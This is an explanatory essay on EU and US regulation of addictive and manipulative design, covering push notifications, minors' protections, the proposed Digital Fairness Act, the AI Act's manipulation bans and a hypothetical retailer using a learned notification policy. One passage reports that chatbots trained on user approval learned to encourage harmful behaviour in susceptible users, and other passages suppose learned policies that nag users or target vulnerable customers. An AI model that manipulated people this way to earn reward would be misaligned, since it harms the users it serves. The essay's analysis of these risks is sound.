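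Push notifications are on both lists of features, but not among the examples of changes. The Commission makes no separate argument about them in its summaries. Its explanation of harm concerns feeds, where it says a constant supply of new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode". The examples aren't exhaustive, so a final decision could still require changes to notifications. So far, the findings give little guidance on how many notifications are too many or how a platform should choose when to send them.

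In criticising TikTok, the Commission treats frequent opening of the app as a possible sign of compulsive use. This bears directly on notification systems, because LinkedIn rewards its notification policy for visits and Douyin rewards its own for getting people to open the app that day. A company that maximises such a measure may be maximising what the regulator wants it to monitor as a warning sign. ByteDance owns both Douyin and TikTok, but the findings don't mention Douyin's learned system.

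The demand that Meta make its recommender less engagement-oriented comes closest to regulating a reward, but compliance is difficult to check. Meta could halve the weight on clicks and add a term for return visits, which are also engagement. To tell whether such a change had helped, the Commission would need evidence on compulsive use or on what people wanted, as well as the new weights.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. Meta had the right to inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in as much as $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which is about $11 billion.

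Both addictive-design cases were still at the preliminary stage in early December 2026, though the Commission had added to its case against TikTok. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes further preliminary findings, issued in July on the protection of minors and in November on recommendations. The November findings concern feeds that show more sad videos or videos about body image to people who show interest in them. The harm comes from the sequence of videos, so testing one recommendation at a time would miss it.

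The legal basis for the demands is open to dispute because the Digital Services Act imposes a general duty to reduce risk but does not specifically ban infinite scroll or autoplay. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis of the Meta findings contestable and argues that their importance is mainly strategic and symbolic. A final decision would let the EU's courts settle how much redesign the Commission can require.

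### Night-time notifications and minors

Rules for minors address notifications more directly. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms that minors can use must protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Micro and small enterprises are exempt (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines recommend that platforms turn push notifications off by default for minors and keep them off during sleeping hours.

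In September 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act. It would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Children of 13 and 14 could use a limited account through a parent's account for up to an hour a day. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree to the proposal.

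New York and California passed similar laws in 2024. New York's SAFE for Kids Act would require a parent's consent before a platform shows someone under 18 a feed based on their data, or notifies them about that feed between midnight and 6 am. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

California's law, SB 976, also requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds. It would restrict notifications overnight and during school hours, but a federal judge blocked that part at the end of 2024, after the technology trade group NetChoice sued. The judge doubted that the rule was well designed to protect children, because it applied to some companies and not others. Under the rule, Facebook could not notify a girl at night that her team had won a championship, but a sports website could.

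In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand for the time being. It also held that NetChoice couldn't bring a challenge based on how the law affected each of its members. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately.

A notification at 2 am can wake a child whichever company sends it, but American courts are wary of laws that restrict some speakers and let others send the same message. A law that covered every app might meet the judge's objection, but it would affect far more speech. California instead exempted sites where users interact only to buy and sell or to review products, so its law doesn't cover most shops.

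### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would apply to any business that sells to consumers in the EU. It would replace the existing directive on unfair practices with rules that apply directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

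The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface.

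It would also forbid ten specific practices outright, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The last of these could cover an app that asks someone every week whether she wants to turn notifications back on. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might well learn to keep asking, since some people eventually say yes.

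The law would also clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A misleading notification could then be unfair because it kept someone in an app, even if they bought nothing. For systems rewarded for visits, this may matter more than any single item on the blacklist.

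Article 17, on addictive features, would give adults the right to turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal's examples are autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. It is uncertain whether a learned notification schedule would count. Phones already let people turn off all of an app's notifications, so a new switch would help most if it turned off only the personalised timing and kept notifications such as delivery updates.

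The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because of the effect on business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. She notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features. That figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. Cunningham and colleagues found that people often make little use of the controls that platforms offer, which is better evidence for her concern about relying on switches.

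ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a rule about "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. The first point is right, but the case for requiring an off switch doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a company that sends six notifications a day would struggle to tell from those words whether it had to offer a switch.

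The limits on personalised prices are narrow. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that a company could not use profiling to set prices in a way likely to harm someone it knows, with reasonable certainty, to be a minor or vulnerable. The company would not have to collect more data to find out. In the invented example earlier, the betting company's free bets all went to people with gambling problems, but the company never identified those people. The rule might not cover a retailer whose system singled out vulnerable customers in the same way, without the retailer knowing they were vulnerable.

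The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for serious infringements across the EU. The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force. The law is still a proposal, and Parliament or the member states may change it.

### Proving significant harm

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by companies of any size that supply or use AI systems. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

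The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

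A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, there must also be a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

A company can break the first ban without intending harm, because the ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it. This is consistent with what Williams and colleagues found when they trained chatbots on user approval. The chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users most likely to reward it.

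Ordinary marketing will seldom meet the last condition, significant harm. Suppose a clothing shop's policy learns to send a woman flash-sale alerts late at night, and she spends an extra €30 a month on things she later regrets buying. She can see that the alerts are adverts, and €30 is probably not significant harm. A casino that uses similar timing to keep a man betting until he can't pay his rent is much closer to what the law bans. Harm can build up over time and fall on a group, but it's unclear whether a million regretted purchases of €30 would add up to significant harm.

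The man's gambling problem might not help a claim under the second ban either, because a regulator would have to show that it amounted to a disability or that the casino had exploited his economic situation. Loneliness and exhaustion would be no easier to bring under the ban. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would recognise more kinds of vulnerability, but only those serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. No published decision appears to have applied either AI Act ban to a marketing system.

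The United States has dealt with harm through lawsuits instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

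The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. That case was more about the sexual exploitation of children and Meta's statements about safety than about compulsive use, and Meta said it would appeal. The Los Angeles case is more relevant to marketing systems because K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed the apps' design, including notifications, rather than particular posts. But the jury considered the products as a whole, so its verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from notifications. It also doesn't bind the courts hearing thousands of similar claims.

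### The ordinary retailer

A furniture chain with two million adult customers in Europe and no social network might buy software that learns when to send each person a notification and how large a discount to offer, with revenue over the next 30 days as the reward. The Digital Services Act's duties on addictive design wouldn't apply, because a shop selling its own goods is not an online platform, let alone a very large one. The rules for minors' feeds wouldn't apply either.

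The chain must tell the truth, respect objections to marketing and follow the rules on consent. Within those limits, EU law sets no daily maximum for notifications to adults and no hours when they must stop. It doesn't require the chain to test whether a policy makes people regret more purchases, or to give that regret any weight in the reward. Data-protection law does require a written risk assessment before profiling that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A system of this size could need one, but the chain doesn't have to publish it or run an experiment to find out whether the risk is real.

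There are reasons to regulate a furniture shop more lightly than TikTok. People spend far less time in the shop's app, and most can easily ignore a sofa advert. A duty to run long experiments would also cost a small retailer a larger share of its sales than it would a large platform. But size is a poor guide to harm when the product is risky. A small online casino or lender could harm one customer more than a social network harms most of its users.

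Existing law also deals poorly with gradual changes in what people want. The chain's policy could teach customers to wait for discounts or to browse furniture every evening even if every message is truthful, every customer has agreed to receive it, and no single purchase causes much harm. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative and addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. A rule against particular features leaves those incentives in place, and a learning system can find another way to earn the same reward.

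Splitting the work between the chain and its software supplier makes oversight harder. Data-protection law usually places the main responsibility on the chain, because it decides why the data is used and the supplier follows its instructions. The chain chose the reward but may not know that the policy has begun to favour late-night messages or customers who are short of money. The supplier could find this out from its records, but has little commercial reason to look if revenue is rising.
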